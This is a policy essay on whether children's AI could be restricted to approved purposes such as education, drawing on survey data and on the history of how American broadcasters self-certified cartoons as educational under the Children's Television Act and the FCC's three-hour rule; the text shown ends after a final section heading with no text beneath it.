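# Can AI for children be restricted to approved purposes, and can the restriction be enforced?

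## What would it mean to allow children only AI built for approved purposes?

A purpose rule allows a product, or exempts it from a restriction, according to what the product is for. For children and AI, it would work roughly as follows. A legislature or regulator draws up an approved list, which software engineers call a whitelist, of purposes it considers worthwhile, such as teaching mathematics or reading text aloud to a blind pupil. Companies may offer children only AI systems that serve a purpose on the list. The rule is attractive because many more adults object to a child confiding in a chatbot every night than to a child practising fractions with one.

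### Approved lists and lists of bans

Most measures that governments and campaigners have put forward instead restrict specific uses of AI and leave the rest open to children. A new New York law requires chatbots to verify users' ages and stops them posing as companions to children, according to The Express Tribune's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026). Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot restrictions* (2025) reports that a coalition of such groups wanted to limit chatbots that "build relationships with users" to adults. A proposal tied to Senator Rick Scott of Florida would forbid children from using AI for therapy and promote safe AI education, according to Arcand's *Proposal Aims to Prevent Children From Using AI As a Therapist* (2026).

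The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, contains a feature rule, which bans particular behaviours or design features whatever the product is for. Providers would have to avoid features that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and the duty would cover general conversational chatbots as well as AI companions (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*).

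An approved list and a list of bans differ most in how they treat new kinds of products. Suppose a company releases a talking diary that asks a child each evening how the day went. Under a list of bans, the diary is lawful until somebody shows that an existing ban covers it or adds a new one. Children use new products in the meantime, including some bad ones. Under an approved list, the diary is unlawful until a regulator decides that keeping a diary is a worthwhile purpose, so this approach keeps out some good products.

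People who want a stricter gate think the first mistake is worse. Fazlullah, Grosshans and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Kids Online in the AI Era*, trace the recent wave of American state laws to a belief that companies must make products safe for minors before release, "not after a child experiences a harm". The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026), arguing against an age limit for chatbots, stresses the second mistake. He says young people would lose educational, productivity and accessibility benefits, while nobody knows how effective enforcement would be. An approved list partly answers Geist's objection because it would keep tutors and screen readers, but children would still lose any benefits left off the list. Like the bans, it would also need age assurance, a way of finding out whether a user is a child.

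### One model behind many products

An old-fashioned arithmetic program can only do arithmetic, so there is little doubt about its purpose. Most chatbots are different because they produce language with a general-purpose model, an AI model that can do many unrelated tasks and underlies many different products. The model maker trains the model, and then an operator, the company or body that offers the product to users, adapts it. The operator writes standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, picks a name and a voice, decides what the system will remember, and perhaps adds filters. The operator and the model maker may be the same company, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The child uses the adapted model by opening an app.

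A purpose rule has to apply to the operator's product rather than the underlying model, because the same model can serve both approved and forbidden purposes. One operator could instruct a model to set fractions exercises and give hints. Another could instruct the same model to act as a devoted friend who remembers secrets, which makes it a companion chatbot, one able to sustain a human-like social relationship with its user. A third might use the model to build an agent, a system that takes actions such as browsing or buying as well as answering.

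That works tolerably for the two rented products but badly for the best-known ones, which give the public the general model with little narrowing. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) points out that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI now include companion features, and SickKids' *The Rise of AI Companions* notes that children also meet chatbots in search engines, voice assistants and interactive toys. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025), which opposes companion bans, complains that they often end up regulating general chatbots too. An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025) supports regulating both, with a ban on companions for under-18s and limits on any general-purpose chatbot that minors can reach.

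### What children use AI for

The fullest recent figures for the United States come from Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17. Common Sense Media is a nonprofit that rates media for families and campaigns for child-safety laws. In the survey, 86% of the children used AI in some form. The table shows the share of those users who had ever used AI for each purpose.

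| Purpose | All users | Ages 9–12 | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment or fun | 89% | 91% | 84% | 91% |
| Schoolwork or homework | 85% | 74% | 91% | 94% |
| Creating images, stories, music or apps | 75% | 74% | 77% | 74% |
| Information or advice about health or body | 57% | 42% | 60% | 75% |
| Advice about the future or goals | 49% | 36% | 54% | 64% |
| Practising conversations or social skills | 40% | 35% | 40% | 50% |
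| Discussing feelings or personal problems | 37% | 29% | 39% | 48% |

Children mostly use the same AI products for schoolwork and personal problems. When Common Sense Media asked children which AI they used most often, 40% named ChatGPT, 24% named a Google product and 4% named an educational tool. Only 38% had ever used an AI-powered learning tool, while 85% of AI users had got help with schoolwork, so at least four in ten AI users must have got that help from something else. A strict approved list would therefore cut off much of children's homework help, as well as stop them confiding in AI, unless the general products could offer them a narrower version.

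The share of children who confide in AI is less certain. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in autumn 2025 with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. It found that 57% had used chatbots to look for information, 54% for schoolwork and 47% for fun, but only 16% for casual conversation and 12%, or about one in eight, for emotional support or advice. The 12% is lower than Common Sense Media's 37% partly because Pew counted all teenagers and Common Sense Media counted only AI users. As a share of all children, the 37% becomes about 32%, which is still far above Pew's figure. Pew also asked about "emotional support or advice" from chatbots, whereas Common Sense Media asked about discussing feelings or personal problems with any kind of AI, and the surveys were half a year apart.

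A third, often-quoted number is higher than either. In a 2025 survey, 72% of American teenagers had used AI companions and 52% used them regularly, according to *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a summary by CSBA, California's school boards association. The survey, Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), told respondents that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could count, even though the makers may not have designed them for that. The total therefore includes general chatbots if teenagers used them as companions. It might have been much smaller if the survey had counted only products sold as companions.

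Parents often do not know how much their children use general-purpose AI. When YouGov surveyed 970 children aged 11 to 17 in France in June 2026, 40% of the 11- and 12-year-olds reported using it at least weekly. Parents put the figure at 26%. Among users of that age, 14% confided in it (Galissaire 2026, *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*).

### Five places to look for a purpose

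Before a regulator can approve a product for its purpose, somebody has to decide where to look for that purpose. There are at least five possible places, and a hypothetical homework chatbot called Fraction Friend illustrates how they differ. A small company has built it for eleven-year-olds on a rented general-purpose model.

The maker's declaration is the easiest to find. The company lists Fraction Friend under "Education" in the app store, and its terms of use describe it as a mathematics tutor. The declaration takes a minute to check and is free to make. A label may also do some harm. Leicht argues in *AI & Child Safety* that the words "for kids" reassure parents, who then stop paying attention to the product.

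The design is what the builders made the product to do. Fraction Friend's standing instructions require the model to offer a hint before an answer, its exercises follow the school syllabus, and it doesn't message children at bedtime to say it missed them. An inspector could read the instructions and see that the company meant to build a tutor.

Yet the underlying model can still talk about divorce or write a love poem, and may do so if a child asks. In this sense, a system's purpose is the range of things it can do, whatever its builders intended. Narrowing that range requires a scope restriction, which is any technical measure meant to make a model answer only requests within its assigned purpose. One bipartisan bill in the US Senate bases an exception on range. It would bar children from certain chatbots, but not from those engineered to answer only on a limited set of subjects. A Senate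 aide told Education Week (2025) that the exception was meant to protect chatbots useful in education.

Children can also use the same product for different purposes. One boy might work through ten problems with it, while his classmate pastes in the whole worksheet and copies out the answers. A girl in the same class might type at eleven at night that nobody sat with her at lunch. The label and instructions are the same for all three children, and only a record of their conversations would show the difference.

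The last sense is effect, meaning what the product does for the child. Fraction Friend has taught the boy something if he can add fractions a month later without help. If he can't, it was educational in the other four senses but failed in the one his parents care about. Use and effect are easy to confuse. In Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), 70% of American teenagers reported using AI for schoolwork, and nearly two-thirds of those used it in ways that the organisation classes as offloading critical thinking. These self-reported habits are a reason to worry about what teenagers learn, but a survey of habits cannot measure learning.

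A product can pass one test and fail another. ChatGPT fails as an educational product by declaration and by range, since its maker offers it for almost anything, but it may pass by use and by effect for a child who uses it to check her algebra. Fraction Friend could pass by declaration and range but fail by use and effect. A statute that permits "educational AI" without choosing among the five tests leaves the choice to whoever applies it, and companies have an obvious interest in the first.

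### Who has proposed such a rule

A complete purpose rule for children's AI would have a list of permitted purposes, a test for what belongs on it and a body to apply the test. No proposal with all three has turned up so far, though one may exist in some bill or consultation response. There are partial versions, from people who want rather different things.

The proposal closest in wording comes from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. Its *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* says that some parents will want ChatGPT to serve only as a learning aid, or "exclusively as a math tool", and that the law should require AI companies to give them that control through an account linked to the child's. The institute argues that parents now have to choose between blocking AI altogether and not knowing what their child does with it. Each family would in effect write its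 own approved list, so no public body would have to define education. The institute suggests that the control could be as simple as a text box. This assumes that a general-purpose model will stay within whatever limits a parent types there.

New York City's public schools have gone further in practice. In September 2026 the city moved to bar AI for pupils through eighth grade (about age 14) and limit it in high school to specific educational purposes, amid worries among teachers and parents about mental health and cognitive development, according to an AFP report in Mathrubhumi. The Next Web's *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did* reports that the ban affects around 600,000 younger pupils and that five high-school pilot programmes are open to at most 50,000. Mayor Zohran Mamdani rejected the industry's view that AI-powered early education is inevitable or necessary.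 The city's policy does restrict AI by purpose, but it covers only the AI that schools provide. In the Common Sense Media census, 44% of children who used AI did so on a school device and 78% on their own device.

Other proposals also prohibit AI for children by default, but make exceptions based on safety rather than purpose. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Agenda for Ensuring Child Safety in the AI Era* would treat AI as high risk by default when children are likely to use it, and would prohibit high-risk uses unless the product met benchmarks set by a committee. Outside auditors would examine educational efficacy only "as appropriate", so in principle a companion that proved safe could pass. California's AB 1064, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025, would have set up a state board to evaluate and regulate AI for children (*New California bill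 seeks protections for kids interacting with AI systems*, 2025). The version that reached Governor Gavin Newsom would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behaviour. Newsom vetoed it, warning that it could amount to an unintended total ban, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

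None of these proposals settles what counts as educational for a whole country and for products children use at home. American television regulators have had to try, because federal law has expected stations to serve children's educational needs since the 1990s. Broadcasters, campaigners and officials have argued ever since over which programmes qualify, and this long record shows how companies behave when money depends on the definition. Stations must supply some educational programmes but can air others too, whereas a purpose rule for AI would bar anything that didn't qualify. A programme is also fixed, so anyone can watch it before deciding whether it is educational, but a parent who tries out a chatbot may have an ordinary conversation and learn little about the one her child will have, as the America First Policy Institute observes.

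## How did cartoons come to count as educational television?

Every American television station needs a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting. In the early 1990s stations had to renew their licences every five years, and Congress decided to use the renewals to get children more educational programmes. Congress believed the market produced "disturbingly little" educational programming for children, according to the FCC's *Policies and Rules Concerning Children's Television Programming* (1995). Squire Rushnell, who had run children's television at the ABC network, calculated that the three big commercial networks together showed 11¼ hours of such programming a week in 1980 but only 1¾ in 1990. The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), a trade body, disputed his 1980 figure.

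### A duty with no definition

In the *Children's Television Act of 1990*, the U.S. Congress told the FCC to consider at each licence renewal how far a station had "served the educational and informational needs of children". A station could point to its overall programming, but this had to include some programmes "specifically designed to serve such needs". The Act limited advertising during children's shows to 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays, but it did not define educational programming or say how many hours of it stations had to show. Committees in both houses wrote that they did not mean to require a set quantity. Deseret News reported that the NAB endorsed the law because it seemed to leave stations the latitude they wanted.

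The FCC had to fill the gap, and in 1991 it defined educational and informational programming very broadly, as anything that "furthers the positive development" of children aged 16 and under "in any respect", including their social and emotional needs. It thought a broad definition would encourage creativity and that Congress wanted it to defer to stations' "reasonable programming judgments". It required some standard-length shows, generally at least half an hour long. But it set no minimum number of hours, partly because it feared that stations would treat a minimum as a maximum.

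Enforcement relied on self-certification, in which the regulated company declares that its own product meets the definition. Each station kept a list of its educational programmes with short descriptions, and sent it to the FCC when applying to renew its licence. Peggy Charren, who founded Action for Children's Television and had lobbied for the Act, said it would have been hard to write anything weaker (Walsh, 1991, *F.C.C. Adopts Final Rule on Children's Television*). But she welcomed the lists, because local activists could use them to check on stations.

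### What the stations claimed

Eighteen months later, the Center for Media Education, an advocacy group, used the paperwork in much the same way. With help from a public-interest law institute at Georgetown University, it examined the renewal applications of 58 stations in eight states, the first to file under the new law. *TV Stations Faulted for Dearth of Educational Fare* (Walsh, 1992) reports that the group found few commercial stations had added educational shows, and many had written new descriptions of old ones.

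A Detroit station listed as educational an episode of *Super Mario Brothers 4*, a cartoon based on a video game, in which "Yoshi learns to have more self-confidence". It also listed *Yo Yogi!*, because the character Snag learns that he can catch a bank-robbing cockroach more easily "by using his head, rather than his muscles". A New Orleans station offered reruns of *Leave It to Beaver*, an old family sitcom, and said that an episode in which one boy confronts another with his fist was about communication and trust. An Arkansas station argued that a Christmas special answered questions about the legend of Santa Claus.

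Another station said *G.I. Joe*, a soldier cartoon with its own line of toys, taught "social consciousness and responsibility", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'GI Joe' as Educational TV?* (1992). The media watchdog FAIR later recalled a Tennessee station's claim that *The Jetsons*, a cartoon about a family of the future, "instructs children about the world in the year 2000".

Few of these descriptions look like outright lies. The one about Snag using his head, for example, may well be accurate. But somebody learns something in nearly every story, so nearly every story furthers a child's development in some respect. A station could meet a definition that broad without making or buying any new programs.

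Some stations did buy new programmes. According to Education Week, most broadcast lawyers were advising their clients to add at least one educational half-hour a week. A few current-affairs shows for children came on the market, but the Center for Media Education complained that stations aired them at 5:30 or 6 in the morning. Its co-director, Kathryn Montgomery, said many stations treated them as "token F.C.C. shows".

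An advocacy group has an interest in publicising the silliest entries, but academic researchers also examined stations' claims. *Broadcasters' License Renewal Claims Regarding Children's Educational Programming* (Kunkel and Canepa, 1994) covered 48 stations that sought renewal in 1992. On average, the stations reported about three and a half hours a week of educational programmes specifically designed for children, but the researchers considered many of these programmes questionable. The list of questionable programmes that Kunkel submitted to the FCC included *G.I. Joe*, *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles* and the sitcom *Full House*. He also found that more than a quarter of stations had broken the reporting rules, some by sending in titles without descriptions.

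The three and a half hours is therefore what stations claimed, and the true amount was probably lower. Neither study tested whether children learned anything from the programmes.

### How self-certification failed

Hayes (1994), in *The Children's Hour Revisited*, blames the Act's apparent failure mainly on its vague standards, but vagueness can't be the whole explanation. Many laws use vague words such as "reasonable", and judges gradually give them a meaning by deciding cases. Nothing like that happened with children's television in the first two years, and a station manager's position in 1992 helps show why.

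The station manager has a licence to renew and a stock of cartoon reruns. A new science programme would cost money and take a slot that a more popular show could fill, while describing *The Jetsons* as a lesson about the future costs nothing. Because the definition accepts a benefit "in any respect", that description is hard to disprove. Even a scrupulous manager has reason to claim too much, since it is unclear what the FCC will accept and listing one more cartoon might help. Valerie Schulte, a lawyer for the NAB, told Walsh that stations couldn't predict the FCC's response, so they put in "everything but the kitchen sink".

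The list then goes to the FCC, which has promised to defer to the station's judgement. The rules don't require a teacher or child psychologist to review it. According to Deseret News, FCC officials argued until Alfred Sikes resigned as chairman in January 1993 that the law was so vague that stations were entitled to call *Leave It to Beaver* educational. As long as the FCC took that view, it made no decisions that could show later station managers what didn't count.

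The manager also has little to fear if an official does object. A station that failed in its duty could lose its licence, but the FCC almost never withdrew one over a programming requirement, and closing a station over a dispute about cartoons would have been drastic. In *How to Improve the Quality of Children's Television*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation that calls for the Act's repeal, Thierer (1996) argues that the FCC could still put pressure on a company indirectly, by threatening to block something else it wanted, such as a merger. If so, that pressure didn't keep *G.I. Joe* off the lists.

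Self-certification also made it hard to tell whether the law was working. An NAB survey of commercial stations found that average educational programming for children had risen from slightly more than 2 hours a week per station in autumn 1990 to 3.6 hours in autumn 1993. A survey by the association of independent stations put its members' average at 4.64 hours in early 1994. But the FCC pointed out that both surveys relied on the stations' own judgment of what was educational, and that the stations that replied may have been the ones making more effort. In its own cursory look at stations' reports, the FCC found that some had counted the game show *Wheel of Fortune* as educational.

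The independent stations' association had one better piece of evidence, drawn from syndicated shows, which producers sell to stations individually. It listed the ones it considered "unquestionably" educational and counted the times they aired in local markets. The total rose from 576 in 1990 to 1,746 in 1993. The association chose the shows itself, but it gave the FCC the list, so others could check it. Supply probably did grow. Even so, the FCC concluded in 1995 that it could not determine how much programming on commercial stations was designed to educate children, or whether the Act had significantly increased the amount.

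If a purpose rule for AI accepted an app-store category as proof, a regulator would have the same problem of counting labels. Companies would also have more reason than stations to stretch the definition, because they would lose their young customers if they didn't meet it.

### The broadcasters' defence

The stations had a reasonable legal case. The FCC's definition expressly covered social and emotional needs, and the Act gave credit for a station's overall programming. The law allowed stations to cite programmes not specifically designed for children as part of their service, but not to rely on them alone. Hughes (2020), in *Kids and Cable*, ridicules the "acrobatic refashioning" of old shows and reproduces a table of programmes that stations cited, including the teenage drama *Beverly Hills 90210* and a ten o'clock news bulletin. The table's title describes these as programmes not specifically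 designed for children, so stations were allowed to cite them. However, the FCC found that many stations failed to distinguish clearly between such programmes and those designed specifically for children.

Broadcasters also argued that entertainment can teach. CBS, Disney and others told the FCC that it was drawing a "false dichotomy" between education and entertainment, since a children's show must entertain to attract an audience. The Children's Television Workshop, which made *Sesame Street*, agreed. The FCC accepted that television can convey positive messages about social behaviour. *A New Day Coming For Kids' TV*, a sceptical column in The Christian Science Monitor, conceded that cartoons had become less violent and were "virtually stuffed with social consciousness".

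This is a good reason to let a cartoon qualify if its makers set out to teach something, but it doesn't do much to defend the 1992 lists. If a station first identifies a lesson in an old sitcom when its licence is up for renewal, it is hard to believe that anyone specifically designed the episode to teach it.

The NAB also had a fair point about timing, because the first applications covered only the months after the law took effect, when stations had had little opportunity to find new shows. That explanation was weaker by 1995, when the FCC noted that stations were still listing *Beverly Hills 90210*, this time as a programme specifically designed to educate children. That October, Representative Edward Markey called children's television "the video equivalent of Twinkies" and urged the FCC to stop stations counting reruns of *The Flintstones*, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers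 Push New Rules for Children's TV*.

The hardest objection to answer was about who should judge what was educational. James Quello, an FCC commissioner, asked whether anyone felt comfortable with the government deciding, and imagined the FCC meeting to discuss the merits of *Yogi Bear*. Thierer complained that officials had already accepted *The Smurfs* and *Fat Albert and the Cosby Kids* but rejected *The Flintstones*. An outside judge would have to defend such distinctions, and sensible parents would disagree about some of them.

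### The proposals of 1993 and 1995

In March 1993, after an informal review of more than 320 renewal applications, the FCC opened an inquiry into tightening the rule. It objected that stations were citing "generalized pro-social themes" to pass off *The Flintstones* and *G.I. Joe* as educational (Walsh, 1993, *F.C.C. Proposes Tighter Rules on Educational TV*). It suggested that education should be a programme's primary objective and entertainment a secondary one, and suggested a guideline of one hour of educational programmes during the week and another at the weekend. The NAB replied that Congress had "clearly rejected the concept of quotas". In the same weeks the FCC held up the renewals of seven stations in Ohio and Michigan and demanded better evidence from them, which showed that it could pressure a station without revoking its licence.

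At a hearing in June 1994, one panel had the title "Will We Know It When We See It?" The FCC gave its provisional answer in April 1995. It dropped the word "primary" and adopted a milder phrase that Disney had suggested, under which education had to be "a significant purpose" of the programme. Shows that met this test would count as core programming, the FCC's term for shows that count towards a station's educational duty, if they also met five other conditions:

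- The station states the educational objective and the target audience in writing.
- The programme airs between 6 a.m. and 11 p.m.
- It has a regular place in the schedule.
- It is of substantial length, such as 15 or 30 minutes.
- The station identifies it as educational on air and tells programme guides to do the same.

An official could check these five conditions from a schedule and a file, without watching any television. The conditions would deal with the 5:30 a.m. slots and the missing descriptions. But officials would still rely initially on the station's word about whether education was a significant purpose of *Yogi Bear*.

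The Children's Television Workshop had asked that producers use independent educational advisers, work to explicit written goals and evaluate whether their programmes were effective. The FCC adopted the idea of a written objective, let broadcasters decide whether to hire advisers and left evaluation out of its definition. It reasoned that a better-informed audience could judge quality better than the government could.

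The FCC was less sure how much programming to demand. It considered monitoring stations for a few years, promising quick approval to those that aired a set amount of core programming, or making that amount a binding standard. For the last two options, it suggested three hours a week, perhaps rising to five. Reed Hundt, the chairman, wanted a three-hour minimum and President Clinton backed him, but in October 1995 the proposals still lacked a majority on the five-member commission, according to Education Week. The FCC did not publish its final rule, *Broadcast Services; Children's Television*, until August 1996.

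## Did the three-hour rule fix the definition?

The rule the FCC adopted in August 1996 kept the broad definition of educational programming that had allowed stations to present *Yo Yogi!* as education. The FCC changed the test for core programming by requiring programmes to meet a list of conditions, and it specified for the first time how many hours of core programming would satisfy the law.

| Condition | What the 1996 rule required | Who could check it |
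|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Educating and informing children is "a significant purpose" of the programme | Somebody who watches it and makes a judgement |
| Objective and audience | The station states the educational objective and the target age group in writing | A clerk can see that the statement exists, but not whether the programme lives up to it |
| Schedule | The programme has a regular weekly slot | A clerk |
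| Length | It lasts at least 30 minutes | A clerk |
| Hours | It airs between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. | A clerk |
| Label | The station identifies it as educational on air and tells programme guides | A clerk |
| Reports | The station completes a report each quarter explaining how its programmes qualify | A clerk, for completeness |
| Quantity | The station airs three hours a week, averaged over six months | A clerk who accepts the station's view of which programmes count |

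Several conditions dealt with habits that stations had picked up since 1991. For example, stations were airing about a fifth of their educational programmes before 7 a.m. The FCC dropped its earlier plan to count programmes from 6 a.m. because 1.3 million children were watching television at that hour on weekdays, compared with 5.1 million at 7 a.m. It also set out penalties milder than the loss of a licence, such as a letter of admonition, a fine or a shortened renewal.

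Three hours a week was a guideline rather than a strict legal minimum. A station that reached it could tick a box on its renewal form, attach its supporting information and have FCC staff approve that part of the application. A station that fell a little short could offer a package that included specials and public-service spots, if it showed an equal commitment to educating children. Any other station had to persuade the commissioners themselves, which few would choose to do. The NAB reported that stations already averaged more than four hours a week, but the FCC suspected that some of that programming wouldn't qualify under the new definition. The guideline's effect therefore depended on how many programmes the definition excluded.

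The FCC said that an entertainment programme with a minor educational message, or one tacked on at the beginning or end, did not have education as a significant purpose. But it would "ordinarily rely on the good faith judgment of broadcasters" and review their decisions "only as a last resort". It again declined to require independent educational advisers. It wanted to avoid sensitive decisions about content, and it defended the rule under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by stressing that stations could choose any topic and any viewpoint.

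The FCC expected the public to do much of the checking. Parents would see from labels which programmes a station was counting towards the three hours, campaigners could examine the station's reports, and each station had to name a person to take comments. The hardest condition to check would therefore be enforced only if someone outside the station watched the programme, disagreed with the label and complained.

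A regulator of children's AI could adopt most of the requirements in the table. A clerk can confirm that an operator has displayed a label, named an age group, written down an objective and filed a report every quarter, but these checks don't show whether the product teaches anything.

### What the stations put on air

The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, rated the labelled programmes each season. *The Three-Hour Rule* (Schmitt, 1999) examined all 44 programmes that ten commercial stations in the Philadelphia area listed as core in 1998–99. Trained raters judged three episodes of each on four points: whether the lesson was clear, whether it ran through the whole programme, whether it would involve children of the target age, and whether they could apply it to their own lives. These ratings and an overall judgement made up a score from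 0 to 8.

Schmitt's team rated 33% of the episodes highly educational, 46% moderately educational and 21% minimally educational, meaning they had little or no educational value. About a quarter of a further 91 programmes from outside Philadelphia were also rated minimally educational. Producers had supplied most of the tapes, which might have made the programmes look better than they were, but Schmitt compared the tapes with random recordings and found little difference.

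The raters could not find a lesson in any of three episodes of the cartoon *Pocket Dragon Adventures*. Some reports to the FCC still read like those of 1992. One station said *Super Mario Brothers* showed "the bad side of greed", and the stated objective of *Jumanji* was to show how characters "survive the jungle by being creative and athletic". When the researchers asked Disney for tapes of *Duck Tales*, Disney could hardly believe that a station had listed it as core. Schmitt thought such claims were now exceptions. Most stations were taking a ready-made block of programmes from their network, and some of the available programmes were very good. *The Magic School Bus*, a science cartoon that the Fox station in Philadelphia showed twice every weekday afternoon, got a perfect score.

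A year later Jordan (2000), in *Is the Three-Hour Rule Living Up to Its Potential?*, repeated the exercise with 41 programmes and put 23% of episodes from 1999–2000 in the bottom group. More than half of the lowest-rated programmes were about sport. Another low-rated programme, the teenage quiz *Pressure 1*, asked contestants how to spell "commitment". The bottom group's share had been 22% in 1996–97, before the definition took effect in September 1997, then 26% in 1997–98 and 21% in 1998–99. Stations already knew in 1996–97 that the rule was coming, so the first figure isn't a clean baseline. Even so, the figures give little sign that the new definition drove out weak programmes.

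Airtime is a fairer measure of what children could watch, because stations repeated the better programmes more often. Minimally educational programmes filled only 4.5 of the 42.5 weekly hours in Schmitt's sample, or about 11%, and Jordan found about the same share. The rule also seems to have moved programmes out of the early morning. According to Schmitt, many had aired before dawn, but by 1999 they ran throughout the day and the week. Labelled programmes were also less violent than other children's television.

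The amount of educational programming settled near the three-hour guideline. The Philadelphia stations averaged 3.3 hours a week in the first season, 4.25 in the second and 3.4 in the third. In 1991 the FCC had feared that stations would treat a minimum as a maximum, and many did.

The broad definition also affected what the programmes taught. In Schmitt's sample, three-quarters of the programmes from the major networks taught social lessons such as cooperation, while programmes about science, history and other knowledge scored higher on average. Social lessons are legitimate, and *Disney's Doug*, one of the best-rated series in Jordan's review, taught them. But if a purpose rule for AI accepted social and emotional development as education, the maker of a companion chatbot could easily argue that its product qualifies because it lets children practise conversation, a social skill.

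In 2008 the advocacy group Children Now published a study of programmes from 2007–08 by Barbara Wilson, Kristin Drogos and Dale Kunkel, who had examined stations' first claims in the early 1990s. They used five factors, including how clearly the programme presented its lesson, how often it repeated the lesson and whether learning was rewarded in the story, according to TVWeek. *Quality, quantity lacking in children's educational TV, study says* (2008) reports that they rated 13% of the programmes highly educational and 23% minimally educational. RBR's *Study lambastes commercial kidvid* puts the share in between at 63%.

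Accounts of the sample size differ. RBR reports 120 episodes of 40 programmes, but a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives 90 episodes (*Children's Television Act*, 2011). The smaller number fits the percentages better, because Next TV's *1 in 8 Kids Shows Meet Educational Bar* counts 12 in the top group and 21 in the bottom one.

The share in the bottom category was the same as in Jordan's review eight years earlier. The share in the top category seems to have fallen a long way from 29% in 1997–98, but part of the fall may come from a change of measure. The 29% matches Annenberg's result for that season, and Annenberg used a different scoring system. Measuring the hours stations offered required less judgement. UPI (2008) reports that 59% of stations offered only the three-hour minimum and 3% offered more than four hours.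 It also reports that more than a quarter of the programmes contained high levels of physical or social aggression.

The broadcasters objected that the study left out qubo, a channel on which the Ion network showed children's programmes around the clock. Children Now replied, in Next TV's *NAB Defends Kids Shows*, that the study covered only programmes reaching more than 30% of the national audience, on the analogue channels that most children could receive. That was a reasonable way to study what most children had available, though it excluded one of the industry's better efforts. Wilson acknowledged that many children's programmes were far worse than the labelled ones, but told the University of Illinois News Bureau that parents should be able to expect high quality from the label "most, if not all, of the time".

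Trained adults gave all these ratings. There is less evidence on what children learned from the programmes, but it is more encouraging. Researchers who followed children's viewing for nine months found that the children reported lessons more often after a favourite educational programme than after a favourite entertainment programme. Girls and older children understood the programmes best. The children also watched fewer educational programmes over the nine months, and the drop was sharpest among older boys.

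### What the FCC enforced

The FCC reviewed the rule's first three years and announced in January 2001 that commercial stations were meeting the three-hour guideline, according to its *Staff Reports on Children's Educational Television*. It used quarterly reports that a sample of 130 stations had filed between 1997 and 1999, as HispanicAd's *FCC Study* (2000) explains. In those same years, the Annenberg raters judged that a fifth to a quarter of labelled programmes had little educational value. The two findings are compatible because the FCC counted hours that the stations themselves had classified as educational.

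Penalties followed the same pattern. More than 600 stations reported about 7,000 violations of the children's television rules in the licence renewal rounds that began in 1996 and 2004, according to GAO, and fines came to almost $3 million. Of these violations, 5,332 were for running too much advertising, 847 concerned other advertising rules, and 731 fell under "public file and other", mostly missing paperwork. Advertising minutes are easy to count, and a station that hid a violation risked a larger fine or even its licence. A station that called a weak cartoon educational risked much less, because it could say it had used its judgement in good faith.

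Outsiders could still challenge a station's judgement by petitioning the FCC to deny its licence renewal. GAO describes a 2004 petition against a Washington-area station. A children's media expert had studied one of the station's core programmes and found "no palpable message, lessons, or curriculum" that would contribute to a child's development. The FCC had not decided the case when GAO published its review in July 2011.

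A second challenge went much further. In August 2005 the United Church of Christ, which has long campaigned on broadcasting, petitioned against the renewal of a Cleveland station owned by Univision, the largest Spanish-language broadcaster in the United States. The station had relied on *Complices al Rescate*, a telenovela, or soap opera, about 11-year-old twin girls, to meet its duty to children. The National Hispanic Media Coalition filed a similar petition in 2006 over two other telenovelas on a San Francisco station. According to the FCC (2007), the petitioners argued that the programmes were for a general audience and that education was not a significant purpose of them.

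The church's expert said that any educational content in *Complices al Rescate* was "incidental" at best, according to Education Week's *Federal File* (2007). Univision claimed the programme taught that "happiness is not found in popularity and money" but in friendship and love. The writer of an NYU Journalism opinion post quoted this claim and thought it as good a life lesson as any. Univision's claim is hard to refute under a definition that includes emotional needs. The petitioners had a better argument about the audience. Their lawyer said the programme was aimed at adults, and a programme for adults cannot be specifically designed for children.

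Univision agreed to pay $24 million and accept two years of conditions. Next TV's *Univision Agrees To Pay $24M To Settle Kids TV Complaint* says the complaints covered 24 stations over 116 weeks, or about $8,600 per station per week. Timing probably had a large effect on the size of the payment. Investors were buying Univision for about $13.7 billion, and Next TV reports that the licences could not be transferred while the complaints were pending. According to the FCC's *Univision Communications* (2007), the FCC approved the sale on the day it announced the settlement. Thierer had argued in 1996 that a merger gave the FCC this kind of leverage. The Washington case had no such deadline and lasted for years.

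The case showed that calling a programme educational could be expensive. But because Univision settled, the FCC (2018) later recalled, the agency did not need to determine whether the company had committed serious violations. Other stations therefore got less guidance than a contested ruling would have given them.

Later settlements returned to conditions that officials could count. In 2018 NBC and Telemundo agreed to pay $495,000 after FCC staff found that some of their stations had missed the three-hour guideline and filed reports with errors. Sports coverage had pushed children's programmes off the air, and the stations had not always rescheduled them. Jordan had noticed the same problem in 2000, when a CBS station in Philadelphia displaced two cartoons sixteen times in 26 weeks and rescheduled one of them for 5 a.m. Even these simple cases could be slow. Twelve of the NBC and Telemundo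 stations had applications pending from the renewal round of 2004 to 2007. Univision later paid another $300,000 because 41 stations had aired too much advertising during *Pokémon*, according to TV Technology's *Univision Pays $300,000 to Settle FCC Investigation into Kidvid Violations*.

### Parents and the label

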